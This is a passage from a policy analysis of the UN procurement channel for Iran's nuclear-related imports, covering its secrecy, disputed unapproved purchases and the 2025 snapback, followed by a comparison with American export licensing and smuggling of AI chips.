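| Reason for refusal | if the refusing government gave one | if the refusing government gave one | no |
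| Result of an end-use check | no right to be told | no right to be told | no |

Iran would at least have known that a check had taken place, because it had to agree to the arrangements.

### What analysts learned from officials

Albright and Stricker used interviews with officials to list the goods in the first 16 proposals, which included frequency changers, a plunger pump and a coordinate measuring machine, used to check the dimensions of finished parts. They counted six proposals with declared users in the car industry, two in oil and gas, and one each in the nuclear, pharmaceutical, dental, cement and aluminium-can industries. The other three were for exhibitions.

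Some evidence supports this inventory, since its users add up to the official total of 16 and its estimate of Germany's share fits the UN's regional breakdown. However, it lists goods and users separately, so an outsider cannot tell whether the carbon fibre was for a car maker or a dental company, and therefore cannot judge whether the reviewers were right to approve it. Albright and Stricker also make at least one mistake. They say that four of the six proposals from the deal's first year were dated May 2017, four months after that year ended.

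Their sources' claims about motives are harder to assess. One official accused Russia of trying to manipulate the whole process, but readers do not know which government the official worked for or what the evidence was. Officials with a complaint are probably more willing than others to talk about confidential meetings.

Informed accounts can also conflict. Albright and Stricker's sources said that Kazakhstan never submitted its proposed uranium sale. DeLozier and Henderson (2018), in *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 2)*, count the sale as a request to the channel that Britain blocked, but give no source. Both accounts could describe the same event if Britain objected when the six powers informally advised Kazakhstan. Albright and Stricker's version fits the official count better, since the Council had refused nothing by mid-July 2017. But Kazakhstan could have applied later that year, when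 the Council refused three proposals. There would probably be no dispute if the UN had named the proposing states.

Analysts had to rely on private sources even for harmless facts. In January 2017 the Washington Institute cited "private communications" as its source for the working group having met 13 times in 2016. The institute complained that most information about the Joint Commission's decisions came from news leaks. An account based on such sources is useful for learning what kinds of goods were involved but a poor basis for judging a particular government's conduct.

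### Why governments wanted secrecy

Exporters had a clear reason to want secrecy. The German company's file named its customer and gave the machine's specifications and perhaps its price, and it went to governments whose own companies made competing machines. The promise not to take commercial advantage of the file would have meant little if the UN had published it. A company that feared exposure might have given up the sale or tried to avoid applying.

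After May 2018, an exporter could also have lost its American customers if its sale to Iran had become public. Secrecy did not hide the sale from the US government, which still saw every proposal.

Protecting intelligence was another reason for secrecy. If the British government suspected the car maker because it had intercepted the company's messages, publishing that reason would have warned the company to communicate some other way. DeLozier and Henderson describe a similar conflict between customs officers, who want to stop an illegal shipment, and intelligence officers, who may prefer to watch it. Closing one supply route can lead buyers to open another that takes a long time to find, possibly in a country whose authorities are less willing to act.

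A licensing office also has good reason to keep buyers from learning which requests fail, but that reason is weak for the procurement channel, because Iran sat in the working group and learned of every refusal. Keeping the outcomes from the public may have kept this information from buyers in North Korea, but not from the buyers the channel was meant to control.

### What the secrecy cost

Outsiders could not check the reviewers' decisions, because the published totals would have been the same whether the 24 approvals by June 2018 followed careful investigations or hurried ones. An engineer who knew a machine's specifications and the factory's products could at least have judged whether the stated use was plausible.

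Such a test would have needed more than the item's name. In 2018 the UN reported that the United Arab Emirates had seized pieces of tungsten bound for Iran. The country that made them, which the UN did not name, replied that they did not meet the criteria for needing approval. The Washington Institute's *In the Scramble to Save the Iran Deal, Don’t Forget Procurement* pointed out that no outside body checked that answer.

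Secrecy also made the deal harder to defend. The Joint Commission had made concessions to Iran on matters such as heavy water, and news of them leaked months before the documents came out. The Washington Institute accepted that these concessions might have been minor and justifiable, but noted that critics took the secrecy as confirmation of their doubts. It suggested that the United States block further decisions until the commission published more. This would have been heavy-handed, since it could also have stopped the commission's routine work.

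The secrecy hampered exporters and licensing officials elsewhere, most of all where the rules relied heavily on the exporting state's judgement. Suppose that Britain refuses the German milling machine because it believes the car maker is a front. The car maker then orders a slightly less precise machine, just outside the Part 2 list, from a manufacturer in another country. Britain's refusal would give that country's government an excellent reason to apply the catch-all rule, but the government probably doesn't know about it unless it has a seat on the Security Council. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group share their own refusals, but the Washington Institute found no apparent mechanism for passing such information to countries with fewer resources.

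### Publishing part of the record

Lincy and Mostatabi wanted the UN to publish the patterns in Iran's buying without the details of individual sales. They proposed that the Facilitator issue a list of dual-use goods that Iran had sought illicitly, including items just below the control thresholds. They also suggested describing the usual transport routes, the places where goods changed ships and the methods that buyers used.

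This would have helped the licensing official with the second milling machine, though less than the car maker's name would have. It would have revealed fairly little to Iranian buyers, who already knew what they had ordered and how they had shipped it. They could still have learned which routes other governments had noticed, so leaving out recent cases would have been sensible. A long list of ordinary industrial goods might have frightened companies away from lawful sales to Iran, which the resolution was supposed to permit, so the list would have needed to explain what made an order suspicious, such as a quantity far beyond the buyer's needs.

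Lincy and Mostatabi expected the UN's confidentiality rules to make such publication difficult, but the rules were probably less of an obstacle than they thought. A list drawn from smuggling cases would not have needed information from any proposal, and the old Panel of Experts had already published much of the material. The bigger problem was that the Council aimed to issue guidance by consensus. In June 2016 Russia drafted an application form for arms sales to Iran, and the Council did not adopt even that because its members disagreed.

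National governments could publish without waiting for the Council. Lincy and Mostatabi cite the intelligence agency of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which reported in 2018 that Iran was seeking vacuum technology, measuring devices and other equipment with missile uses. The agency said Iranian front companies sent goods to Iran through China, Malaysia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. American export prosecutions and sanctions notices give similar details, often with names. These sources are useful, but they cover only what each government chose to investigate and disclose, and a small licensing office may not have time to look for them.

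Albright and Stricker wanted more information shared among officials and banks. They wanted every state to report its refusals of sensitive goods to the UN and the working group. They also proposed telling banks and their regulators which proposals the Council had approved or rejected, so that banks could look harder at any high-tech sale without approval. This might have helped honest exporters, because their banks would have had official confirmation that a sale was lawful. But the information would have reached many people, and a bank could have closed the accounts of a company refused because of an incomplete form. Telling banks only about approvals would have been safer.

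The working group could also have published more detailed statistics, although the small numbers made anonymity difficult. One state made all five proposals in the second half of 2018, so a breakdown by product might have told competitors a good deal about its exporters. The group could have avoided this by combining several years. By the end of 2019 there had been 44 proposals, enough for a table of broad product types, kinds of buyer and outcomes. The group could also have sorted the five refusals by general reason, such as an incomplete file or doubts about the end user, without revealing intelligence.

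The number of end-use checks would have been the easiest figure to publish, because a count identifies no company. But exporting states would first have had to tell the working group about each check they made.

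## Purchases outside the channel, and what could be done about them

In April 2018 the United Arab Emirates told the UN that it had seized four shipments of dual-use goods bound for Iran without the Security Council's approval. The United States told the UN that it believed two other dual-use commodities had reached Iran without approval. These reports are the main public evidence of nuclear-related buying outside the channel. Over the following year, the countries that had made or re-exported the goods disputed most of these cases.

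The table shows where each case stood in June 2019.

| Goods | Reported by | Reply from the country of manufacture or re-export | On the Part 2 list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tungsten segments | UAE (seized) | tungsten content not above 90% | disputed |
| 10 capacitors | UAE (seized) | voltage and stored energy too low | disputed |
| 1 mass spectrometer | UAE (seized) | meets the criteria; investigation continuing | yes, both governments agree |
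| 1 titanium rod | UAE (seized) | exporter says no; government needs to examine it | unresolved |
| Carbon fibre | US (delivered 2017) | does not meet the criteria | disputed |
| Aluminium alloys, at least 50 tonnes | US (delivered 2016–17) | maker's country: its companies sent none to Iran; re-exporter's country: no indication that they met the criteria | disputed |

### The goods seized in the United Arab Emirates

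The Emirati authorities relied on the declared specifications or on specialised tests, but the United Nations did not report which they used for each item. The method matters for the tungsten because the Part 2 list covers certain hollow tungsten cylinders, and segments of them, only if the metal is more than 90 per cent tungsten by weight. The United Nations' *Sixth report of the Secretary-General on the implementation of Security Council resolution* (2018) records the manufacturing country's answer that the 40 segments did not meet that threshold. The Emirati officials had the segments and could have tested a sample. If they did, their finding deserves more weight than a company's records, but if they only read the shipping papers, the manufacturing country probably had better information.

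The question about the capacitors should have been easier to settle. According to the reply, their voltage rating was too low to meet either of the list's two sets of criteria, the lower of which starts at 750 volts. Manufacturers normally print the rating on the case, so a photograph might have been enough to check this.

The mass spectrometer is the strongest of the six cases. A mass spectrometer identifies the elements and isotopes in a sample by sorting charged atoms by mass, so a laboratory can use one to test drinking water for metals or to measure how far uranium has been enriched. The country where this one was made agreed that it was on the list, so sending it to Iran required approval. That country was still investigating in June 2019, according to the United Nations, and the UN's June 2020 report does not mention the case. The manufacturer may have sold the instrument in good faith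 to a customer elsewhere, as the Finnish company did with its frequency converter in 2011. Customs officers stopped the instrument, so the case shows only an attempted purchase.

The country of manufacture confirmed that the titanium rod was meant for an Iranian company. The exporting company had decided that the rod was not on the list, but its government wanted to examine it before agreeing. The list covers titanium alloy in this form only if it is very strong and more than 75 mm across, so measuring the rod might have shown that it was not covered. The UN did not say in June 2019 whether anyone had arranged an examination.

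The UN's dates for the seizures also conflict. In June 2018 it dated them to May 2016 and April, July and December 2017, but its next two reports mention only May 2016 and April 2017.

### Carbon fibre and aluminium

The American report was potentially more serious, because it concerned carbon fibre and aluminium that had reached Iran. Both materials can be used in centrifuge rotors if they are strong enough. The United States first reported them on 27 April 2018 and sent more details in October, including that there were at least 50 tonnes of aluminium. That is about two lorry loads, which would be a lot for a centrifuge workshop though very little for a construction industry. Lincy and Mostatabi inferred from the UN's wording that the United States had detected the shipments but that they had not come from American territory.

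The country that made the carbon fibre replied that the fibre was not on the list. The two replies about the aluminium alloys were less direct. The country that made the alloys said its companies had not sent them to Iran, which left open who had sent them and how strong they were. The country that had reportedly re-exported them confirmed that some aluminium had gone to Iran before May 2017, but said it had no indication that this metal met the criteria. A government could truthfully say that without having tested the metal or asked the manufacturer about it.

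All the governments involved had reasons to favour their own version. The United States announced that it was leaving the nuclear deal eleven days after its first report, and evidence of Iranian violations would have helped justify that decision. If the exporting countries had accepted the American version, they would have had to admit to breaching a binding resolution. The United States did not make its evidence public, so outsiders could not judge whether it had measured the materials, seen a contract or inferred their quality from who the buyer was.

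Lincy and Mostatabi report that in June 2018, before the replies arrived, the EU called it "regrettable" that some exports of listed items had breached the resolution. The replies later supported that statement only for the mass spectrometer.

Several governments also reasoned in their replies that an item needed no approval because it was not on the Part 2 list. The UN did not point out that this reasoning overlooks the catch-all rule, which suited cases such as aluminium just below the threshold going to an unknown Iranian buyer. The governments may have considered the rule and found no reason for concern, but the UN mentions only the list in its summaries.

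### German intelligence and missile purchases

German intelligence agencies published more about Iranian buying than most governments did. Their reports were mostly about missiles, though the press sometimes treated them as proof that Iran was breaking the nuclear deal. Albright and Stricker quote Baden-Württemberg's state agency, which reported that Iran was trying hard to speed up its ballistic missile work and needed precise manufacturing equipment for it. Hesse's agency described how Iran used academics and research exchanges to obtain sensitive technical information, according to Lincy and Mostatabi.

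The federal government drew a different conclusion about the nuclear side. UN officials discussed the reports with the government in Berlin in November 2017. According to the UN, the government cited the federal intelligence agency's finding that the evidence, as far as the agency could verify it, showed no violation of the JCPOA. Later that month, the government told the UN that it had no indications of purchasing activity in Germany that breached the rules on nuclear-related goods. On missiles, it said it had "no evidence" of a breach, which was a slightly weaker statement because it could still have had suspicions.

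These statements do not contradict the state agencies. An Iranian company did not breach the resolution by asking a German manufacturer for a machine tool. A breach required somebody to supply the tool without approval, and the attempts that intelligence agencies report often failed.

Some missile purchases could still have broken the nuclear rule, which covered listed machine tools whatever their use. Albright and Stricker thought Iran might sometimes apply through the channel and declare a false civilian use, if it judged this more likely to succeed than smuggling. They concluded from the German reporting that smuggling was the more common method for missile and military goods.

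In August 2018 the press reported that a shipment with possible missile uses had been stopped at Heathrow. The British government told the UN that customs officers had seized seals, packing rings and similar parts because the exporter had no valid licence. The exporter then applied for one and received it.

The other case suggests the opposite. UN staff examined the wreckage of cruise missiles and drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019, and found that parts of the missiles' fuel system had been exported to Iran in March 2018 and a drone's ignition coil in 2016. This is good evidence that Iran's weapons makers were still obtaining foreign components while the channel was open. It is not evidence about centrifuges, but it shows what the UN could learn when its staff could physically examine the equipment.

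### Why the lack of reports proved little

Until the spring of 2018, the official record showed no breaches. In mid-2017, and again on 8 December 2017, the UN said that it had received no reports of nuclear or dual-use goods going to Iran in breach of the resolution. By that December, the Emirates had held at least one of the four shipments for 19 months and, if the UN's later dates are right, all four for at least seven months.

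The statement was accurate, but it covered only what governments had told the UN about Iran's imports. A violation could appear in the UN's reports only if a government detected it, recognised the goods as controlled and decided to report it. The Emirates took almost two years to report the first case, and the UN did not publish a reason. Emirati officials may have needed time for tests, or may not have known that the UN wanted the information. A government might also have kept quiet to avoid embarrassing a trading partner or damaging the deal, as some states may have done in the last year of the old expert panel.

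The same caution applies to the later statements. The United Nations told the Security Council in December 2019 that it had received no new reports of this kind. But in July 2019 the US Treasury had sanctioned a group of companies and individuals in Iran, China and Belgium, accusing them of buying materials for the company that makes Iran's centrifuges. Evidently, a government could make a detailed public accusation without the UN recording it as a new case.

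Such sanctions listings are useful leads but weaker evidence than a conviction, because the Treasury does not have to prove its accusation in court before it acts and seldom publishes the intelligence behind it. Prosecutors do have to prove their case, but the charge is usually a breach of American export law, which covers many goods that were never on the nuclear lists. A conviction for sending electronics to Iran through Dubai therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone bypassed the channel.

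In March 2018 Albright and Stricker reported that no evidence had emerged of banned sales from the United States, Europe or Japan, where Iran's buyers had often looked for suppliers. This is more informative than the UN's negative finding, because these countries had experienced investigators and the United States had a strong incentive to publicise violations. Albright and Stricker were more worried about parts of Asia, especially China, but mainly because China had submitted no proposals.

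### Who should have stopped an unapproved purchase

Iran answered the Emirati and American reports in a letter of 1 June 2018. Its ambassador wrote that it was "the responsibility of the exporting State to seek approval" and that the UN should do more to inform states that did not know the rules.

Iran was right about the procedure, because only the exporting side could submit a proposal. But the resolution also covered transport and bound every state, so on a literal reading Iran had its own duty if an Iranian ship carried the goods.

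The critics reply that Iran could have refused goods that arrived without approval. The government could have ordered customs officers to hold any listed item until the importer produced the Council's approval letter.

Iranian customs would have found it hard to refuse goods bought outside the channel, because an officer would have had to recognise a controlled alloy from papers that may have described it as building material. Albright and Stricker wanted the other parties to press Iran to create a proper export control system, which Iran had said in the JCPOA it intended to do. Such a system would have trained officials to recognise controlled goods entering or leaving the country. Albright and Stricker thought the effort worthwhile only if Iran stopped smuggling goods for its own military programmes, since officials could hardly be expected to block their own government's purchases.

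That last condition is the main weakness in Iran's position. When the buyer was a state body, the Iranian government was itself the customer, and the exporter's failure to apply was no excuse for accepting the goods. The government could reasonably have shared the blame with the exporting state if a private importer had evaded the rules.

### Investigators, reports, returns and penalties

The channel's rules provided few ways to respond to a suspected unapproved purchase. The UN Secretariat could write to the governments concerned and summarise their answers, but it had no panel of investigators and could not make anyone reply. In the case of the titanium rod, the Emirates had the rod and another government wanted to examine it, but no official was responsible for arranging an examination.

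Lincy and Mostatabi proposed in July 2018 that UN experts inspect seized goods and publicly confirm their specifications. They noted that the UN had done this for missiles and other arms but did not appear to have asked for access to the goods in the Emirates. This would have been an easy improvement. A technician with access to the tungsten, the capacitors and the rod could probably have resolved three of the six cases in a few days. The aluminium and carbon fibre cases would have been harder because those goods were already in Iran.

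States also had no fixed duty to report what they found. Under Resolution 1929, a state that inspected suspect Iranian cargo had to send the sanctions committee a first report within five working days. That duty ended with the old sanctions in January 2016. If a similar duty had continued, the UN would have heard about the first Emirati seizure in the spring of 2016, while the shipping records were recent and the manufacturer could still have traced the order.

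The parties could have kept the reporting duty without keeping the sanctions. But a rule requiring the world's customs services to report on Iranian cargo would have looked to Iran much like a sanction. Iran might have more readily accepted a duty to report only confirmed cases involving listed goods.

There was no procedure for getting goods back either. Lincy and Mostatabi suggested applying the channel's rules to purchases already made. If unapproved goods had gone to the nuclear programme, the IAEA would learn their location and have access to them. If they had gone to another industry, the exporting state would ask for an end-use certificate and inspect the goods, and could require their return until the Council approved the sale.

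Approval after the event could have worked for a machine tool or a mass spectrometer, which the buyer could send back. It would have done much less about carbon fibre that a workshop had already wound into tubes. It also carries a risk that Lincy and Mostatabi do not discuss. If the worst consequence of skipping the procedure is having to follow it later, a company has little reason to apply until it is caught. The remedy would have needed a penalty, such as a period in which the working group refused every proposal for that buyer.

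The deal set no specific penalty for an unapproved purchase. A party could take its complaint to the Joint Commission and, if the dispute procedure failed, stop performing some of its own commitments or begin snapback. Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat restored sanctions, even partial ones, as grounds to stop performing its commitments. A government that discovered 50 tonnes of suspect aluminium therefore had to weigh acting on it against the risk of losing the limits on enrichment, and for almost any single shipment it made sense not to take that risk.

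Individual governments could still prosecute the exporter, cut the Iranian company off from their banks or refuse its next proposal. These measures could hurt a company that wanted to keep trading openly, but a front company could close and reopen under another name.

### Whether the channel was an effective check

Mark Fitzpatrick, Michael Elleman and Paulina Izewicz judged the channel an effective check in *Uncertain Future* (2019), a book in the Adelphi series of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Albright and Stricker doubted that it could monitor effectively without major changes. The UN called the channel "operational and effective" in December 2018, but the same passage encouraged companies to use it, so the statement was not an independent assessment.

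The disagreement is partly about what the channel was supposed to check. Its record is fairly good if the test is whether governments examined the sales that states submitted. By June 2020, according to the United Nations, the Council had approved 33 of 48 proposals and refused five. Nobody has publicly shown that a buyer misused approved goods, but this is much less reassuring because no one is known to have checked how the goods were used.

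It is harder to tell whether the channel prevented or exposed purchases outside it. In its favour, there were few known allegations of such purchases, and supplying countries rebutted most of them. No public case from these years establishes that listed goods reached Iran's nuclear programme without approval. But the rebuttals came from governments with a stake in the matter, and nobody tested the goods independently.

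Iran's later centrifuge work gives more reason to ask whether it bought goods outside the channel. After Iran stopped implementing its commitments in February 2021, the IAEA found that it had exceeded the permitted number and types of centrifuges "by a considerable margin", as the United Nations reported in December 2025. The advanced machines need carbon fibre or special steel, and there is little sign that the channel approved such materials for the nuclear programme. Iran may have used stocks that it bought before 2016, learned to make the materials itself, or imported them without approval. Of these explanations, only unapproved imports would mean that the channel had failed.

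Several kinds of data could narrow this down:

- **Material from the centrifuges.** Inspectors with samples and purchase records might be able to establish when and where a manufacturer had produced the fibre or steel. This would be the most direct test, though Iran would have to cooperate.
- **Licence and customs files.** A country could compare its exports of listed goods to Iran with the Council's approvals. Ordinary trade statistics are too coarse, because one customs code can cover both controlled and uncontrolled alloys.
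- **Seizures, with the effort behind them.** Fewer seizures after 2016 would suggest less smuggling only if customs officers were searching as hard as before.
- **End-use checks.** Even a random sample of ten approved machines would have shown whether buyers generally kept to their declarations.

On the available evidence, the Adelphi paper's judgement is reasonable for sales that went through the channel but goes too far for sales outside it. Albright and Stricker identified the right weaknesses, particularly the lack of end-use checks, but had little evidence that Iran was exploiting them for its nuclear programme.

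### How snapback ended the channel

The channel ended because France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked snapback over Iran's nuclear activities, above all its enrichment, not over unapproved purchases. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,247.6 kg of enriched uranium in May 2025, according to figures the United Nations published the following month. That was about 46 times the deal's limit of 202.8 kg, the uranium content of the permitted 300 kg of uranium compound. The stock included 410.6 kg enriched to 60 per cent, although the deal allowed enrichment only to 3.67 per cent.

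The three governments warned on 9 June that they would consider snapback if there was no satisfactory agreement. Israel attacked Iran four days later, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities on 21 June. Talks resumed later in the summer without success. On 28 August the three governments told the Council that Iran was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments, which started the 30-day period. By 27 September the Council had not adopted a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and the UN Secretariat notified member states that the old resolutions applied again.

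For governments that accept the notification, a ban replaced the permit system. A German company that wanted to sell the milling machine to the Iranian car maker could no longer seek approval under Resolution 2231. Russia, China and Iran rejected the notification. In their view, the permit system continued until 18 October and then expired, and no UN rule has restricted the sale since. Nobody had to decide which view applied to a pending sale, because no state submitted a proposal in the second half of 2025.

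One of the two main questions in the legal dispute is whether the three European governments had followed the necessary steps. They say they activated the JCPOA's dispute procedure on 14 January 2020 and that the agreement's coordinator confirmed this the same day. Iran replied that not all the other participants had recognised the move and that nobody had completed the procedure. Russia said in June 2025 that the procedure had never begun and that the Joint Commission had not met to consider the matter.

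Russia's claim about the meeting is hard to reconcile with the record from the time. In June 2020 the UN reported that the commission had met on 26 February to address both Iran's steps away from the deal and the effects of the American withdrawal, and it urged the parties to settle their differences "within the dispute resolution mechanism". That suggests the procedure was under way but does not show that the parties finished it.

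The text of the resolution favours the Europeans more clearly. Under paragraph 11, the 30-day period starts with a notification from a participant that *believes* another is significantly failing to perform. The Joint Commission does not have to agree. If it did, Iran could have blocked snapback by itself.

The other part concerns fairness. Iran and Russia argue that governments which broke their own side of the bargain cannot use its penalties. The factual complaint has some merit. The Europeans' special trading company was only beginning to process its first transactions by June 2020, two years after the United States restored its sanctions. The Europeans answer that the resolution laid down a clear procedure and that they followed it "to the letter". No court has ruled on the question. In its letter of 19 August 2025, China relied more on the political argument that snapback would damage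 the chances of a negotiated settlement.

### The old committee and panel since 2025

In September 2025, snapback formally restored the bodies that had enforced the earlier ban, including the 1737 Committee and its Panel of Experts, but they have done no work. The committee had still not met by 10 September 2026, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. It had no chair because the Council's members had not agreed on who would lead the Council's subsidiary bodies that year.

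The panel never had any members. Appointing experts required consensus (UNN, *Russia and China ended the UN mandate for independent monitoring of sanctions*). China and Russia rejected eight candidates whom the UN Secretariat had proposed in April, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the resolution. Russia said that the Council had ended its work on the Iranian nuclear issue when Resolution 2231 expired, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The existing mandate ran out later that month. The British ambassador said that the sanctions still bound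 every state, because the veto affected only the experts who would have monitored them.

The veto showed that restoring the sanctions did not guarantee their enforcement. Under the snapback procedure, Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions. But the committee needed their cooperation to begin work, and the panel's mandate needed a new resolution every year, which either country could veto.

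By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). A group of like-minded governments could share intelligence and publish cases without Russian or Chinese consent. But it would have less authority with states that consider the sanctions expired, including the suppliers that most worried Albright and Stricker.

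The IAEA cannot fill the gap at present. It withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025, and in late October 2026 its director general told the Council that inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Russia and China voted against holding the Council meeting. If customs officers in the Emirates stopped another load of tungsten today, their government could still report it to the UN, but there would be no panel to examine the metal and no working committee to discuss the result.

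## What the channel suggests for vetting AI chip purchases

Iran's buyers used trading companies to hide their identities and sent restricted goods through third countries. American prosecutors now describe much the same methods in the trade in AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models. The leading chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, such as the H100. The United States alone decides on their sale, through export licences, without approval from any international body or a vote for the buyers' governments.

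### American chip licensing in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency, has controlled advanced AI chips since October 2022. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send them to about 40 countries. They also needed one for any buyer, anywhere, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

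A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters also need a licence for exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities. The rule also restricts chips that would give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of computing, wherever the chips are.

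In the five new countries, recipients with US headquarters are exempt, subject to monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). As with the procurement channel's notifications, a report replaces approval. But the channel exempted goods based on their purpose, such as equipment for the Bushehr reactor, while BIS exempts buyers based on where they are headquartered. A US headquarters is weak evidence of what will happen to a chip, since several of the smuggling cases began with companies in the United States.

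The United States has allowed some sales to China of the H200, a more advanced chip than the H100, on a case-by-case basis. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 in China, though it had earned $2.4 billion in three months from less advanced chips. Congress was about to add two more controls to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of next-generation Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track or count advanced chips after export.

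### Proposals for an international register

Several researchers have proposed agreements to track chips from the factory onwards. The proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is the closest to the procurement channel. National agencies would license chip sales under a multilateral body, with quotas and different classes of buyer. A central register would record each chip's serial number, owners, declared use and transfers. Customs officers would check shipments against the register, and certified auditors would visit the larger data centres.

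*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would begin among allied states. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a register. Members would promise not to use their best chips for excessively risky training runs and would restrict other countries' access to those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also considers shared export controls under which a sale would need a licence from an international authority.

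The strictest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would support a ban on developing superintelligent AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate existing chips and track new ones. States would have to give at least 14 days' notice of transfers, slightly more than the ten days the nuclear deal required for Fordow and Arak. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

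An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists the Iranian channel as the one novel monitoring method in the nuclear deal. But Baker's scheme for chips borrows mainly from nuclear inspections, and he does not apply the channel's approval procedure to chip sales. A comparison of the channel's rules with those for chips is therefore mostly inference, and it sets a working procedure against a national control and some drafts.

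### The evidence on smuggling

The best-documented cases are American prosecutions, though most remain allegations. *5G CATS* (2026), an engineering paper about tracking chips, summarises two from California. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China over almost three years through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. On 1 October 2026 officers arrested the owner of a server business, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers by the same route with false end-user papers. In both cases investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards.

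Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, finds a common pattern in cases that prosecutors filed between November 2025 and October 2026. A front company buys the hardware in the United States, the paperwork lists a buyer who never receives it, and a broker in South-East Asia ships it on to China. One alleged front was a property company in Tampa, Florida. The Finnish frequency converter of 2011 followed a similar path through Pakistan and Dubai.

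Prosecutors had charged eleven people in these four cases, and two had pleaded guilty. In November 2026 the US government counted 17 defendants in six investigations involving "billions of dollars' worth" of chips, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. *5G CATS* cites a reported estimate that $1 billion worth were smuggled in the three months to July 2025. That is about 32,000 chips at roughly $31,000 per H100, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figure. A full year at the same rate would come to 128,000, close to the median for 2024. The match could be partly luck, because smugglers charge a premium and newer chips cost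 more.

In October 2026 Nvidia said that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount of diversion, tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in that view, and the detected cases are a minimum, as the seizures of Iranian goods were. Still, the comparison with China's existing capacity matters. Even $1 billion in a quarter is less than half of what Nvidia recently earned per quarter from legal sales of weaker chips to China.

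The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, shows that refusing to supply a buyer may not stop shipments to its affiliates. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, American agents and Singaporean officers conducted an end-use check there, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. But Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a press report that a Malaysian subsidiary went on receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months.

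Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law. The joint government statement in November 2026 confirmed the criminal investigation but announced no charges. The agencies have not published the inspectors' findings, so it is unclear whether the suspicion came from chips found missing during the visit or from records.

### Performance limits and chips designed to meet them

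The American controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 scores about 16,000. In October 2023 BIS set the main limit at 4,800, with a lower one for chips with high performance per unit of area.

Nvidia had already designed around the first version of the rule. The October 2022 limits applied only to chips that also communicated quickly with one another, so the company sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept most of their computing power. BIS dropped the connection test a year later. Nvidia then offered the H20, which scores about 2,400. In April 2025, the United States began requiring a licence for the H20 too.

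Iran's suppliers could exploit a similar gap with frequency changers that ran just below the 600 Hz limit. The rule for chips is easier to evade in one respect, because a buyer can link thousands of weaker chips to do much of the work of a smaller number of better ones. A buyer cannot combine two 590 Hz frequency changers to drive a centrifuge at 1,180 Hz. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists linking weaker chips among the practices that export controls do nothing to prevent, even though the controls rest on the assumption that somebody can prevent them.

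A limit on the total processing performance (TPP) each buyer can acquire would help. The remote computing part of the November 2026 rule sets a limit of 12 million TPP, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A buyer would need 5,000 chips with the H20's rating to reach that limit, and would lose some performance in connecting them. An approval system for chip sales could add up each buyer's purchases in the same way, but it would have to recognise when apparently separate buyers were the same one.

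The procurement channel's catch-all rule left borderline items to the exporting state's judgement. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) instead puts the burden on the companies that manufacture and package chips. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled unless the manufacturer can show otherwise or the designer is on an approved or authorised list. The 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption.

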